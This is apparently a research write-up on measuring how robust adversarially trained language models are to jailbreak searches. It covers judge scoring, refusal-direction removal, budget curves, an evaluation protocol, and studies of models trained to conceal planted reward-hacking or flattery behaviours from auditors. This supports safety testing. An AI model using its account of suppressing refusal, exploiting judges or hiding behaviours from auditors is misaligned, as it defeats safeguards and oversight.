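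Giving the search a larger budget is the easiest of these tests to run but one of the hardest to interpret, because three of the four explanations predict that success will rise. An example with invented numbers shows how much the judge's feedback can matter. Suppose a working prompt needs two changes to its parent, and the mutator makes each change in one attempt out of 20. If the judge gives partial credit for the first change, the search keeps it and then looks for the second, which takes about 40 attempts in all. Without partial credit, the mutator has to make both changes at once, which takes about 400 attempts. Although the target is equally vulnerable in both cases, a search limited to 100 attempts would succeed about 96% of the time with partial credit and 22% without it.

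Attacks on embeddings don't require finding the right words, so they are useful for checking whether a harmful behaviour is still there. But a large enough change to the embeddings can make a model produce almost any text, so researchers need to limit the size of the change and compare the results with those for the original model.

Light fine-tuning can similarly test whether adversarial training has damaged a behaviour or only taught the model to refuse. If the model has only learned to refuse, a few examples should bring the behaviour back, whereas relearning a damaged behaviour should take more data.

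Several earlier results each fit one column of the table better than the others. R2D2 resisted GCG but not TAP, as surface recognition predicts. SecPO's models also resisted a kind of reinforcement-learning attacker they had never trained on, which supports the explanation that refusal widened. Circuit breakers, which alter the internal states behind harmful text, come closest to a deliberate attempt to weaken the behaviour, but Schwinn and Geisler's embedding attack broke them every time, so the behaviour was evidently still recoverable.

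The results for Gemini 2.5 are more ambiguous, because either lost signal or surface recognition could explain why Beam Search almost stopped working on it while TAP often succeeded.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal, which developers usually treat as a drawback of safety training, is also evidence about what the model has learned. A model that relies on the wrong cue to recognize harmful requests will also refuse harmless requests that contain it.

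The cleanest test would take a set of harmless requests and word each one in two ways, once plainly and once in the style of a known attack. Let $R$ be the share of requests the model refuses. The effect of style is then

$$D=R(\text{harmless, attack style})-R(\text{harmless, plain style})$$

If $D$ grows during adversarial training, the model is relying more on style. If the model instead refuses more of the plainly worded requests about sensitive topics, it has become too broad in what it refuses.

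R2D2's refusal of "Tell me a story" is a clear case of reliance on style. AdvGame's Llama model is a subtler case. Its compliance fell sharply on harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks but rose slightly on XSTest. The two tests use different requests, so they don't give an exact value for $D$, but the model had clearly become more likely to refuse prompts for attack-like wording and not for dangerous-sounding topics.

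This happened even though AdvGame's training included harmless requests disguised as attacks, which should have made the model less likely to use the disguise as a cue. The drop was much smaller for AdvGame's Qwen model, which resisted PAIR and TAP slightly better than the Llama model did. So, at least for Qwen, resisting those searches doesn't require relying heavily on attack-like wording.

The Polish PLLuM models look more like a case of overly broad refusal, since the harmless prompts they refused covered the same topics as the harmful ones.

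A model that rarely refuses the harmless requests in these tests may still rely on surface patterns, because it could have learned to recognise a feature that none of those requests contain. A low refusal rate is therefore weaker evidence against such reliance than a high rate is for it.

### Refusal inside the model

Researchers have found that chat models encode refusal largely along a single direction in the residual stream, the running internal state that each layer reads and adds to. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) later examined what happens to this direction when training perturbs the model's hidden activations.

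They compared Llama 2-chat 7B with two further-trained versions. One had adversarial training on perturbed embeddings, and the other had latent adversarial training with perturbations at the fourth of its 32 layers. To find the refusal direction, they ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activation $h$ at the last token in layer 14:

$$r=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} h(x_i^{\text{harmful}})-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} h(x_i^{\text{harmless}})$$

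They then removed this direction while the model was answering. If $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, each activation $a$ in the residual stream becomes

$$a'=a-\hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}a$$

This subtracts only the part of $a$ that points along $\hat{r}$. The researchers applied it at every layer and token, then counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused.

They also measured how concentrated the representation was by applying singular value decomposition to the differences between paired harmful and harmless activations. This method finds the directions along which the differences vary most, and the table gives the share of the variation that the first two account for.

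| Model | First direction | Second direction | Requests still refused after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| With embedding perturbations | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| With latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues found that latent adversarial training concentrated about three quarters of the variation in refusal in two directions, though they had expected it to spread refusal out. The refusal direction taken from the model trained this way was also the most effective one to remove from all three models.

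They conclude that latent adversarial training makes a model more vulnerable to having its own refusal direction removed. The comparison with the original chat model doesn't really support this, since the difference between 16.9% and 20.4% could be chance. The advantage of embedding perturbations is much clearer. However, the experiment covers only one small model from 2023 and one way of interfering with refusal.

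The low numbers in the last column matter more for the four explanations. Removing one direction stopped all three models from refusing most of the harmful requests, so neither form of adversarial training had made the model unable to respond to them. Some of the replies may have been useless, though, because the researchers counted refusals without grading the answers. Abbas and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on a little data undid ordinary safety training. The adversarial training experiments in earlier sections did not test whether fine-tuning would undo their models' resistance as easily.

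With the right wording, an attacker who can only type text can have an effect similar to subtracting a direction from a model's activations. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), jailbreaks weakened five refusal directions by 10% to 58% compared with the same harmful requests in plain form. The paper's method trains a model to encode refusal along several independent directions, so that if an attack suppresses some of them, the others can still produce a refusal. Latent adversarial training did nearly the opposite in Llama 2. If refusal depends mainly on one or two directions, an evolutionary search may need to find only one kind of wording that suppresses them.

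Abbas and colleagues used plain requests, so this evidence doesn't settle whether the trained Llama models refuse a wider range of prompts or only familiar ones. A more direct test would measure how strongly attacks in an unfamiliar style activate the refusal direction before and after training. Stronger activation after training would suggest that the models refuse more widely, while an increase only for familiar attacks would suggest that they recognize surface features.

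More specialised neurons are also poor evidence of robustness. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on perturbed embeddings. Many of its neurons became more specialised; for example, 6 out of 10 of the words that most strongly activated its adjective neurons were adjectives, compared with 2 out of 15 with ordinary training. Yet classifiers trained this way were among the least robust in the study.

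### Replies that give the search nothing to climb

Altinisik and colleagues' attack results look a lot like the effect of lost signal. The team trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then tried to change its classifications by replacing words. One attack, A2T, uses the gradient to choose which words to replace. Another uses particle swarm optimisation, which, like an evolutionary search, improves a population of candidates without a gradient.

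On IMDB reviews, training on PGD-perturbed embeddings cut the success rate of the gradient-guided A2T attack from 59.5% to 43.0%, while the particle swarm's rose from 46.4% to 66.2%. On a second set of reviews, A2T's rate fell from 33.8% to 20.9%, while the particle swarm's stayed at about 80%. The trained classifiers still had many weaknesses, but the gradient had become less useful for finding them. Other differences between the attacks, such as how they choose replacement words, could also explain the pattern. Training on actual word replacements cut the particle swarm's success rate on IMDB to between 30% and 35%.

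The argument for lost signal in a modern commercial model comes from *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026). Mitra attacked four models using MAP-Elites, with an archive that sorted prompts by strategy, encoding and length. The six strategies included role play and appeals to authority, and the encodings disguised the text, for instance with a simple cipher. Each search ran for up to 30 generations with a population of 30, or about 900 prompts.

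The highest score against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.8 out of 1. Every strategy scored 1.0 against Devstral-small-2, a coding model without dedicated safety training. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every strategy stayed at 0.4. Mitra attributes this to Claude's soft refusals, which acknowledge the scenario and steer the conversation elsewhere. Because every prompt scored the same, the search had no basis for selecting which ones to evolve.

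The mechanism is plausible because MAP-Elites replaces a prompt only when a new one scores higher. When all the scores are equal, each cell keeps the first prompt placed in it and the search picks parents at random, so it no longer selects for better prompts.

But the score may be flat because of how the judge grades replies. Mitra's judge checks for stock refusal phrases and gives 0 to a refusal, 1.0 to compliance and 0.4 to anything ambiguous. A polite change of subject and a reply that gives half the answer could both score 0.4. This judge might also have given the two near misses in the paint catalogue example the same score, even though one came closer.

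Mitra checked 50 replies by hand and estimated that the judge had misclassified about 12% of them, mostly by scoring ambiguous replies as refusals. This check measures whether the judge put replies in the right category, but not how much replies within the ambiguous category differ from one another, which is what matters here. The scale is also unclear because the paper's description of the judge doesn't include the criteria for a score of 0.8.

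The request makes the scores even harder to interpret. To avoid handling dangerous material, Mitra used one generic request for help with something harmful, without specifying the harm. A sensible reply might well be vague, and this judge would score a vague reply 0.4 whether or not the model was safe. The request can't fully explain Claude's 0.4, though, because the other models scored higher with it. GPT-4o-mini flatly refused direct requests and role play, so Claude's 0.4 was the worse score on those strategies.

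Even if the signal was missing, that may not explain why the search failed. There are only 36 combinations of strategy and encoding, and 900 prompts are enough to try each one about 25 times without guidance. If one worked reliably against Claude, random guessing should have found it. Simpler explanations are that none of them worked or that the judge couldn't recognise success. Mitra lists the judge, the small budget and the generic request as limitations, and doesn't claim that Claude would withstand a larger search.

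It is also uncertain which model produced the scores. Mitra dates the experiments to January 2026, but Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as retired on October 22, 2025. The paper doesn't specify the version or how Mitra accessed the model. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as an error in the date.

A better test would rerun the search with specific requests and a judge that compares pairs of replies, as Rainbow Teaming did. If the search then made progress, the original judge was the problem. Shi and colleagues switched to finer scoring for TAP's attacks on Gemini for much the same reason. The researchers would also need a version of the target from before its safety training. Otherwise, they couldn't conclude from a flat score that training removed the signal.

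### Models trained to hide a planted behaviour

With jailbreaks, it is hard to tell whether a model has lost a behaviour or is only withholding it. Researchers can distinguish the two by planting a behaviour in a model, training the model not to disclose it, and measuring the behaviour and its disclosure separately.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a single model to pursue a reward-hacking objective, which means exploiting flaws in how its training scored it, and then to conceal that objective. Four human teams investigated the model without being told the objective, and three identified it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which extended the method to 56 models.

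Each AuditBench model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some are obvious, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in certain situations, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees. The researchers planted half of them by training on example conversations and half by training on documents that describe the behaviour.

Many models then admitted the behaviour when asked. To stop this, Sheshadri and colleagues used automated questioning to collect confessions, then trained the models on those replies with the admissions removed. Half of the models received only this supervised fine-tuning, while the other half were trained with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also penalised the original confessions.

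The concealment generalised to new questions. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the models on 50 prompts and reply openings that were not in the training data. Models trained on documents confessed about 51% of the time before concealment training and about 2% after KTO. For models trained on conversations, the rate fell from about 9% to about 1%. These figures come from the project's announcement and appear to predate a correction to the KTO data, but the revised paper shows the same pattern. The new questions were designed to draw out a confession, as the training questions were, so this test resembles testing Llama 2 on held-out prompts from the old search.

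Every model still showed its planted behaviour more often than the original Llama did in situations designed to bring it out, so weakening of the behaviour can't explain the drop in confessions. The behaviours survived partly because the concealment training included examples meant to preserve them. The result therefore shows what training can do, but not what ordinary adversarial training usually does.

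An automated investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator ran 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. Its average success rate across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and had only supervised concealment training, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and then with KTO.

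The two groups also acquired their behaviours differently, so that difference of 29 percentage points cannot be attributed to concealment training alone. The investigator could succeed without the model disclosing anything, because it could spot flattery in an ordinary conversation and, with ten guesses, could sometimes be right by chance.

Comparisons between models with the same kind of planted behaviour are more informative. In scaffolded text completion, a second model writes up to 100 varied passages, which the target continues as plain text rather than in a conversation. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with supervised concealment training and 82.6% of runs on those with KTO, even though the KTO models admitted almost nothing when questioned directly. The KTO models had learned to hide the behaviour in conversation, which is close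 to surface recognition.

Tools that read or alter the model's internal activations lost more of their usefulness. On document-trained models with supervised concealment training, they raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On those trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 points compared with conversation alone. One tool, which pushes the model's activations towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

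For models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points, so it isn't safe to assume that a change of format will always expose a hidden behaviour. But none of the tools was an evolutionary search. The scaffolded tools generate many prompts at once but don't score the replies and build new prompts from the most successful ones, so it is unknown whether selection would help.

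Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found a gap between what models disclose and what they know, similar to the one in AuditBench. They trained models to act on a piece of knowledge, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. They elicited the knowledge most effectively by writing the opening of the model's reply and letting the model continue.

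Models without concealment training seem easier to investigate, though the evidence is thin. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the study covered only five models, and its behaviours and auditing methods differ from AuditBench's. A proper control would run AuditBench's investigator on models with the same 14 behaviours before any concealment training. Sheshadri and colleagues already had those models and had measured how often the models confessed.

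## Measuring the vulnerability that remains

To find out how vulnerable a model still is after adversarial training, researchers have to search for new attacks on that model. Even strong attacks made for a different model can give a very misleading result. Samvelyan and colleagues took the prompts that Rainbow Teaming had evolved against Mistral 7B and tried them on Llama 2-chat 7B, where 1% worked. When they ran the search against Llama 2-chat itself, 95% of the resulting prompts worked.

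A new search isn't enough by itself to measure the vulnerability that remains, because its success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, how the researchers treat failed runs, and how often the judge is wrong.

### Prompts evolved against other models

The Mistral result comes from a larger comparison. Samvelyan and colleagues tested prompts evolved against each of four models on the other three and on GPT-4o, using three archives of 100 prompts for each original target. They generated four replies to each prompt and counted a success if Llama Guard classified any reply as unsafe.

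| Prompts evolved against | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, prompts were about half as successful on other models as on the model they were evolved against. They transferred better from safer models to less safe ones. Prompts evolved against Llama 2 worked 64% of the time on Mistral, compared with 1% in the other direction, because a search against an easy target doesn't select for prompts that would also work on a harder one.

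Replaying attacks found against the original model understates the vulnerability of its adversarially trained version, which is harder to attack. After Llama 2's adversarial training, replayed attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time, compared with 39% for attacks found in a new search. Testing the original Llama 2 with prompts found against Mistral understates its vulnerability for the same reason, since Llama 2 is harder to attack than Mistral.

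Transfer tests are still useful for estimating the risk from an attacker who can't query the target. Llama 3's prompts succeeded 66% of the time on GPT-4o, which shows that GPT-4o is vulnerable to this kind of attack. But a low transfer rate wouldn't establish that a target is robust, since prompts from another model might succeed more often.

### Success as a function of budget

Let $T_g$ be the number of queries an attacker needs for the first success on goal $g$. The attack success rate over $n$ goals with a budget of $Q$ queries per goal is then

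$$\mathrm{ASR}(Q)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{g=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[T_g\le Q]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the attacker succeeds within the budget and 0 otherwise. Plotting this for every $Q$ gives a budget curve, and a published ASR is one point on it.

In the simplest case, every attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. All $Q$ attempts then fail with probability $(1-p)^Q$, so

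$$\mathrm{ASR}(Q)=1-(1-p)^Q$$

The table compares a model on which 1% of attempts work with one on which training has reduced that to 0.1%.

| Queries per goal | $p=1\%$ | $p=0.1\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 800 | 99.97% | 55.1% |
| 5,000 | over 99.99% | 99.3% |

The training is equally good in every row, but a developer who tested with 100 queries would report that the attack success rate fell from 63% to under 10%, while one who tested with 5,000 would report almost no improvement. In this example, the training made attacks take ten times as many queries, which is hard to see from any one point but obvious from the full curve. The same curve could serve both Jain and colleagues, who care how much effort an attack takes, and Nasr and colleagues, who care whether a patient attacker gets through.

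### Why real curves look different

Goals differ in difficulty, which makes the curve flatter than the formula predicts. Suppose that for half the goals 2% of attempts work, and for the other half none do. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but the ASR is only 43% at 100 queries and never exceeds 50%.

The Gray Swan figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show this flattening. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of a hundred attempts succeeded 63% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the second figure would be 99%. Evidently, some scenarios were much harder than others, or later attempts repeated ideas that had already failed. Either way, the single-attempt rate alone was not enough to predict the 63%.

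Evolutionary search also breaks the assumption of independence. Each prompt descends from earlier ones, so its chance of success depends on what the search has already found. If $p_t$ is the chance that attempt $t$ succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, the formula for one goal becomes

$$P(T\le Q)=1-\prod_{t=1}^{Q}(1-p_t)$$

The value of $p_t$ rises when the search builds on near misses and falls when the population fills up with variations on a bad idea. A search can therefore do much better or much worse than independent guessing with the same average starting prompt.

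Restarts help when searches get stuck. If a run achieves a particular goal with probability $r$, then at least one of $k$ independent runs achieves it with probability $1-(1-r)^k$. If a run of 200 queries has a 40% chance of success, four such runs have an 87% chance, while a single run of 800 queries may do little better than 40% if it stops making progress after the first 200. Most of Nasr and colleagues' searches levelled off early, so they would probably have succeeded more often with the same budget split into several runs.

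### Runs that end without success

When a search fails after 800 queries, the researchers know only that $T_g$ is greater than 800. Dropping such runs makes a defence look weaker than it is, because only the runs in which the attack succeeded remain.

Nasr and colleagues' medians leave out failed runs, so they can understate how much a defence slows an attacker. For GPT-5 Mini, adding Spotlighting raised the median from 58 queries to 73.5. But the search's success rate also fell from 75% of tasks to 47%, so the median with Spotlighting is more than 800 queries when failed runs are included.

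Counting failed runs as using the full budget is better than dropping them, but the resulting average is still only a lower bound on the true average. The budget curve avoids this problem because a run that failed after 800 queries counts as a failure at every budget up to 800, with no assumption about larger ones.

Sometimes runs stop at different points, for instance because the money runs out. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, handles this case:

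$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}(Q)=1-\prod_{q\le Q}\Big(1-\frac{d_q}{n_q}\Big)$$

Here $n_q$ is the number of goals still under attack at query $q$, and $d_q$ is the number for which the attack first succeeds at that query. The estimate is valid only if the reason for stopping a search is unrelated to its progress. A researcher who abandons searches that look hopeless will overestimate the ASR.

### No successes in 300 attempts

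A test with no successes does not show that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent attempts is $(1-p)^{300}$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1\%$$

If no attempts succeed, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. With one success in 300, about the result of Llama 2's replay test, the bound is roughly 1.6%.

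If 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker with 800 independent attempts will succeed at least once more than 99.9% of the time, as the earlier table shows. A developer would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes to lower the bound to 0.1%, and even then an attacker with 800 attempts could succeed at least once 55% of the time.

The attempts must also be independent. Three hundred prompts descended from one parent are closer to a single attempt than to 300, and 300 attempts at the same goal provide little evidence about other goals. Researchers should therefore calculate margins of error by resampling whole goals or runs instead of individual prompts.

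The bound also applies only to attacks from the same source as those tested. Samvelyan and colleagues' three Mistral archives contained 300 prompts, and about three of them worked on Llama 2. That result shows that such prompts rarely work on Llama 2, but it was no use for predicting the 95% success rate of a search against Llama 2 itself.

### Counting computation instead of queries

Queries are a poor unit for comparing different kinds of attack. One GCG step tries over a hundred suffixes, while one step of a template attack sends one prompt. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues instead counted floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic arithmetic operations. A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2NL$ FLOPs to process $L$ tokens.

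They tested three attacks:

- JailBroken picks one of eight templates at random, such as a role play or an encoding, and applies it to the original request. It learns nothing from failed attempts.
- PAIR uses Qwen2.5 7B to rewrite its prompts.
- GCG tries 128 suffixes at each step instead of the usual 512.

The cost of one step is

$$c_{\text{JB}}=2N_M L_{\text{gen}}+2N_J L_J$$

$$c_{\text{PAIR}}=c_{\text{JB}}+2N_A L_A$$

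$$c_{\text{GCG}}=c_{\text{JB}}+131\cdot 2N_M L_{\text{opt}}$$

where $N_M$, $N_J$ and $N_A$ are the sizes of the target, the judge and PAIR's attacker, and each $L$ is the number of tokens involved. The 131 consists of 128 passes to test the suffixes and an allowance of 3 for the gradient.

For each model and attack, the researchers plotted the share of goals broken against the average computation per goal as the query limit rose from one to ten. Each run stopped when it succeeded or reached the limit. They summarised each curve by $C_{@0.5}$, the average computation per goal at the first limit where the attack broke at least half the goals, or infinity if it never did. Because this average includes failed runs, the computation per successful jailbreak is about twice $C_{@0.5}$ when half the goals are broken.

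The researchers used 200 harmful behaviours from HarmBench and ten random seeds, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The table gives the share of goals broken within ten queries. The figures in brackets are $C_{@0.5}$ in trillions of operations (TFLOPs).

| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 100% (59) | 100% (11) | 100% (9) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 31% (∞) | 42% (∞) | 50% (52) |
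| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 52% (521) | 75% (80) | 67% (41) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 54% (504) | 79% (72) | 90% (26) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% (20) | 99% (16) | 99% (8) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81% (174) | 97% (34) | 98% (13) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% (400) | 97% (39) | 94% (23) |
| Qwen3 4B | 36% (∞) | 98% (31) | 86% (21) |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 67% (189) | 75% (45) | 83% (25) |

The Tulu 3 models are successive stages of one model's general training, not adversarial training. Supervised fine-tuning made the model much safer, but the next two stages undid part of that, raising JailBroken's success rate from 50% to 90% and halving its $C_{@0.5}$. A developer who tests a model after adversarial training and then trains it further should therefore test it again.

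Qwen3 4B SafeRL is the closest to an adversarially trained model, because its developers used reinforcement learning on attacks written in ordinary language. The training reduced PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% and raised its $C_{@0.5}$ by 43%, but made little difference to JailBroken. GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%, and on JailbreakBench it rose from 28% to 63%. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that GCG's suffixes look nothing like SafeRL's training data. That could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable.

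With very little computation, PAIR did better against Qwen3 SafeRL than against the original Qwen3 model, but this reversed as the computation increased. Someone who tested the models only with very little computation would have concluded that the training had failed.

The protection also varied by topic. Under JailBroken, $C_{@0.5}$ for SafeRL was about five times as high for harassment as for cybercrime, so an average over all goals can hide a topic on which the model is easy to attack.

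### Larger models and larger budgets

Larger Qwen2.5 models were harder to break with both GCG and the template attack JailBroken, and the gain in resistance differed much less between the two attacks than the rise in $C_{@0.5}$ did. From the smallest model to the largest, $C_{@0.5}$ rose 20-fold for GCG and 2.8-fold for JailBroken, but part of each rise comes from the extra computation needed to run a larger model. With the typical text lengths in the paper, a GCG step takes about five times as much computation on the 7B model as on the 0.5B one, which leaves a factor of roughly four for greater resistance. A JailBroken step takes only about 1.1 times as much, because most of the computation goes to running the judge, which is the same size in both cases. That leaves a factor of about 2.5.

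Measuring attacks in FLOPs is suitable for estimating an attacker's costs, but it mixes a model's resistance with the compute needed to run the model. Comparing models of the same size, like the two Qwen3 4B models, avoids this problem, and so does reporting the number of queries alongside FLOPs.

The absolute figures look doubtful too. By the paper's formula, a judge with 8 billion parameters needs about 29 TFLOPs to read 1,800 tokens, the low end of the stated range. But the paper reports only 8.2 TFLOPs for an entire JailBroken attack. The numbers would roughly fit if the stated lengths were in characters instead of tokens. Such an error would affect all the attacks similarly, so the comparisons between them should still hold.

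The ten-query limit is a more serious restriction. An infinite $C_{@0.5}$ means only that the attack didn't break half the goals in ten queries. JailBroken got a finite value on Tulu 3 after fine-tuning by reaching exactly 50%, so a slightly lower success rate would have made it infinite. Ten GCG steps with 128 candidates each produce 1,280 candidates, compared with 256,000 in a standard attack. The GCG column therefore covers only the start of a search and can't show how a full one would end.

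The paper also tests suffixes made for one model on another, though it names two different models as their source. The suffixes succeeded 15% of the time on Qwen3 8B, and the success rate levelled off early. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that extra computation would not have helped, but ten queries are too few to show this. The paper doesn't give the success rate of plain requests to Qwen3 8B, so it is unclear how much the suffixes contributed.

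The evidence suggests that more attempts usually help the attacker more than a larger model helps the defender. Nasr and colleagues' search needed hundreds of queries on some tasks, and AdvPrompter nearly doubled its success rate against the original Vicuna by making six attempts instead of one. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks improved predictably with more computation, while larger models were not consistently more robust. Training on more attacks doesn't always help the defender much either, as Freeman and colleagues found when they increased the number from 500 to 30,000.

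### Judges that make mistakes

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to the judge's errors. Suppose a model never complies with a harmful request, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of its replies. If the search stops at the first flagged reply and the errors are independent, the attack will appear to succeed on 40% of goals within ten queries and 99% within a hundred. In practice, errors tend to cluster on certain goals, so there are fewer false successes, but their number always grows with the query budget. These errors also matter more when the defence is good, because they make up a larger share of the few recorded successes.

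One of Ehghaghi and colleagues' examples appears to be such an error. The goal was to get instructions for downloading files from a piracy site without getting caught. PAIR rewrote the request nine times, each time making it vaguer than the original. The last version asked how to set up a file-sharing program to download open-source software. The model explained how, and the judge marked the reply as unsafe. The judge receives only the rewritten prompt and the reply, so it can't detect that the prompt has drifted from the goal. Giving it the original goal as well would be a simple fix.

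The choice of judge can change a result considerably. Of 100 replies to Rainbow Teaming prompts, GPT-4 judged 66% unsafe, human annotators 70% and Llama Guard 77%. Samvelyan and colleagues also evolved prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The automatic evaluation classified every prompt in the final archives as a success, but human experts put the success rate between 80% and 94%, depending on the model.

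Search makes judge errors worse because it selects high-scoring prompts, including those scored highly by mistake. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates really work, and the judge catches all 10 but also flags 2% of the rest. The search then reports about 30 successes, of which about 20 are false. Rechecking those 30 with a second judge that has the same error rate but makes independent mistakes would leave less than one false success on average.

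A search can exploit flaws in the judge that scores its prompts. This happened when Rainbow Teaming used Llama Guard's score to choose its prompts, and when the attacker against StruQ learned to repeat a string. Judges built on the same model may share flaws, so the final judge should ideally be a different model, and the search should never use its scores.

Checking for a concrete action, such as an email sent to the attacker, is more reliable than asking a model whether the attack succeeded. Even so, the automatic check in Nasr and colleagues' competition sometimes failed, and human judges had to decide the appeals.

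### A protocol for testing a trained model

A fair test of adversarial training could go as follows:

1. Keep the model from before the training, and choose a set of goals that played no part in it.
2. Run the same search on both models, with the same goals, mutator, judge and query budget. Start each search from scratch.
3. Restart the search several times on every goal, with different random seeds.
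4. Repeat the test with a second search method that works differently, such as an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Give both attackers a description of the defence.
5. Rescore the apparent successes with a separate judge.
6. Have people check a random sample of the successes and of the failures, without telling them which model produced each reply.
7. Give both models the same harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous and some worded like attacks.
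8. Publish the full budget curves, the number of failed runs and the results for each kind of goal.

Running the search on the original model is essential because it shows whether the attack works at all. A third model, given the same amount of fine-tuning without adversarial examples, would help show whether those examples or fine-tuning in general caused any difference in resistance.

Human attackers are hard to keep the same from one test to the next. In one of Nasr and colleagues' challenges, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. A filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, so the difference probably arose because the two versions drew different participants or because people reused prompts that had worked elsewhere.

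Restarts matter for comparing search methods as well as models. *NAAMSE* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2026) compares three versions of an evolutionary search on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The full version draws on a library of over 128,000 attack prompts and mutates the ones that score well. Its prompts scored 79.8 out of 100 on average, compared with 54.8 for mutation alone and 42.9 for the library alone. But the library alone also found a prompt with a perfect score, on its sixth attempt, while mutation alone never got above 80.4, so the ranking of these two versions depends on whether they are judged by their average or best score. Each version ran once, for ten iterations, with the same model as target, mutator and judge. Several restarts and a different judge would show whether the ranking holds.

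For the human checks, sampling the failures is as important as sampling the successes. Let $a$ be the share of goals that the judge counts as broken, $u$ the share of those that people confirm, and $v$ the share of the remaining goals on which people find a success that the judge missed. The corrected rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{corrected}}=a\,u+(1-a)\,v$$

If the judge reports success on 10% of goals, and people confirm 80% of those successes and find missed successes on 5% of the other goals, the corrected rate is 12.5%. Checking only the reported successes would have given 8%. Pai and colleagues had three other language models review their search's top-scoring prompts, and all three rated the attacks as successful. This suggests that few of the top-scoring successes were false, but it can't reveal successes that the original judge missed.

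Pai and colleagues also show why the test needs harmless requests. They scored two dummy agents, one that refuses everything and one that tries to comply with everything. Higher scores mean worse failures. The agent that always refuses looked excellent on attacks, scoring 4.5, but it scored 79.9 on harmless requests. The compliant agent scored 69.1 on attacks and 7.7 on harmless requests.

Real defences can have a milder version of this problem. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence completed 74% of the users' tasks, and their search succeeded on every attack task. Adding the PIGuard filter reduced the search's success rate to 71%, but it also reduced the share of users' tasks completed to 39%. An assistant that fails at most of its users' tasks will also fail at some of the attacker's, so part of the apparent gain in security may have come from making the assistant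 less able to complete any task.

With 100 goals, five restarts and 200 queries per run, the full protocol needs up to 100,000 replies from each model for each search method. That is more than a single Rainbow Teaming run needs, but only about 2% of the 4.6 million replies used to train SecPO on Llama 3.1 8B, so a developer with enough compute for in-loop training also has enough to test the result.

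### When the search finds nothing

If a developer follows the whole protocol and neither search breaks a single goal, the model may be robust, or the searches may have stopped too soon. Nasr and colleagues, for example, attacked Data Sentinel, which detects prompt injections by checking whether incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret key. Their reinforcement-learning attacker made almost no progress at first, because the defence immediately rejected its simple prompts and gave them all low scores. Midway through training, it found a few prompts that partly worked, and soon refined them into an attack that exploited the details of the defence. Stopping the test before then would have made the defence look more robust than it was.

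A larger query budget tightens the statistical bound for the search that was run, but the bound doesn't cover an attacker with a better mutator, a different starting point or an idea the original mutator would never have proposed.

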